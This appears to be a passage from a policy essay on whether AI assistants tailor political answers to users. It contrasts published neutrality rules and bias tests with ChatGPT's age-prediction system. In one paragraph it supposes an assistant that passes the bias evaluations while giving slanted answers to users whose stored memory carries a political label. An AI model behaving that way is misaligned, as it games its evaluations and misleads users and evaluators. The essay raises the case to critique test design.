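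Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. This reticence applies where reasonable people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and Claude should still state well-established facts plainly. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. On political questions, that usually means using the same default for everyone.

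Under the constitution, Claude should adjust its answers if there are signs that a user is a minor, but it should not make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The constitution has no similar passage about politics. A rule requiring the same answer whatever the user's politics would make such a passage unnecessary, but the constitution does not explain this.

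A company's published rules may not fully explain how its model answers. Timoneda points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that annotators combine the written rules with their own judgment, and that developers can add hidden instructions or filters to the finished model. Because companies disclose only part of this process, outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a particular answer. A company may also have rules it hasn't published, and its model may not follow the ones it has.

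### What the companies' own tests vary

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. As Timoneda notes, the tests vary the wording of the prompt, not the user, and each test conversation consists of a single prompt and answer. OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts written with five slants, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic's November 2025 test used pairs of prompts that ask for help with opposing positions, and checked whether the model helped equally well with both.

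These tests do contain some information about the user, since a loaded question is a cue to the user's views. OpenAI's evaluation checks, among other faults, whether an answer echoes and amplifies the question's slant, so it partly tests accommodation to an opinion. It can't detect accommodation to a profile, a stored memory or an earlier conversation, because none of the prompts includes one.

An assistant would get full marks on both evaluations if it gave perfectly balanced replies when it had no information about the user but left out the other side's arguments whenever its memory contained a political label. Every user with a label would then get a slanted answer. The companies could test for this by running their existing prompts once each with a liberal profile, a conservative profile and no profile. Equal help with opposing essays is still worth measuring, because people on both sides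 ask for essays, but it doesn't show whether a user's political label changes the answers.

### How ChatGPT handles uncertainty about age

In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system in ChatGPT to predict a different trait, age. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If it predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra protections, such as limits on graphic violence and sexual role play.

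OpenAI also says that ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers when the system is not confident of a user's age or has too little information. This will misclassify some adults, who can check in their settings whether these are on. They can remove the protections by confirming their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Users can therefore see a consequence of the guess, but they must give up more privacy to correct it.

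This default makes sense because one mistake is worse than the other. An adult treated as a teenager loses some content for a while, whereas a 14-year-old treated as an adult may see something harmful. In politics, assuming that a user is conservative is no safer than assuming they are liberal, so the equivalent default would be an answer written for neither.

The method for correcting a wrong guess about age doesn't work for politics either. A selfie is reasonable evidence of age, but no photograph or document shows what someone thinks of a fuel tax. The company would have to ask users to declare their politics and then keep the answer, which is the kind of data Article 9 protects.
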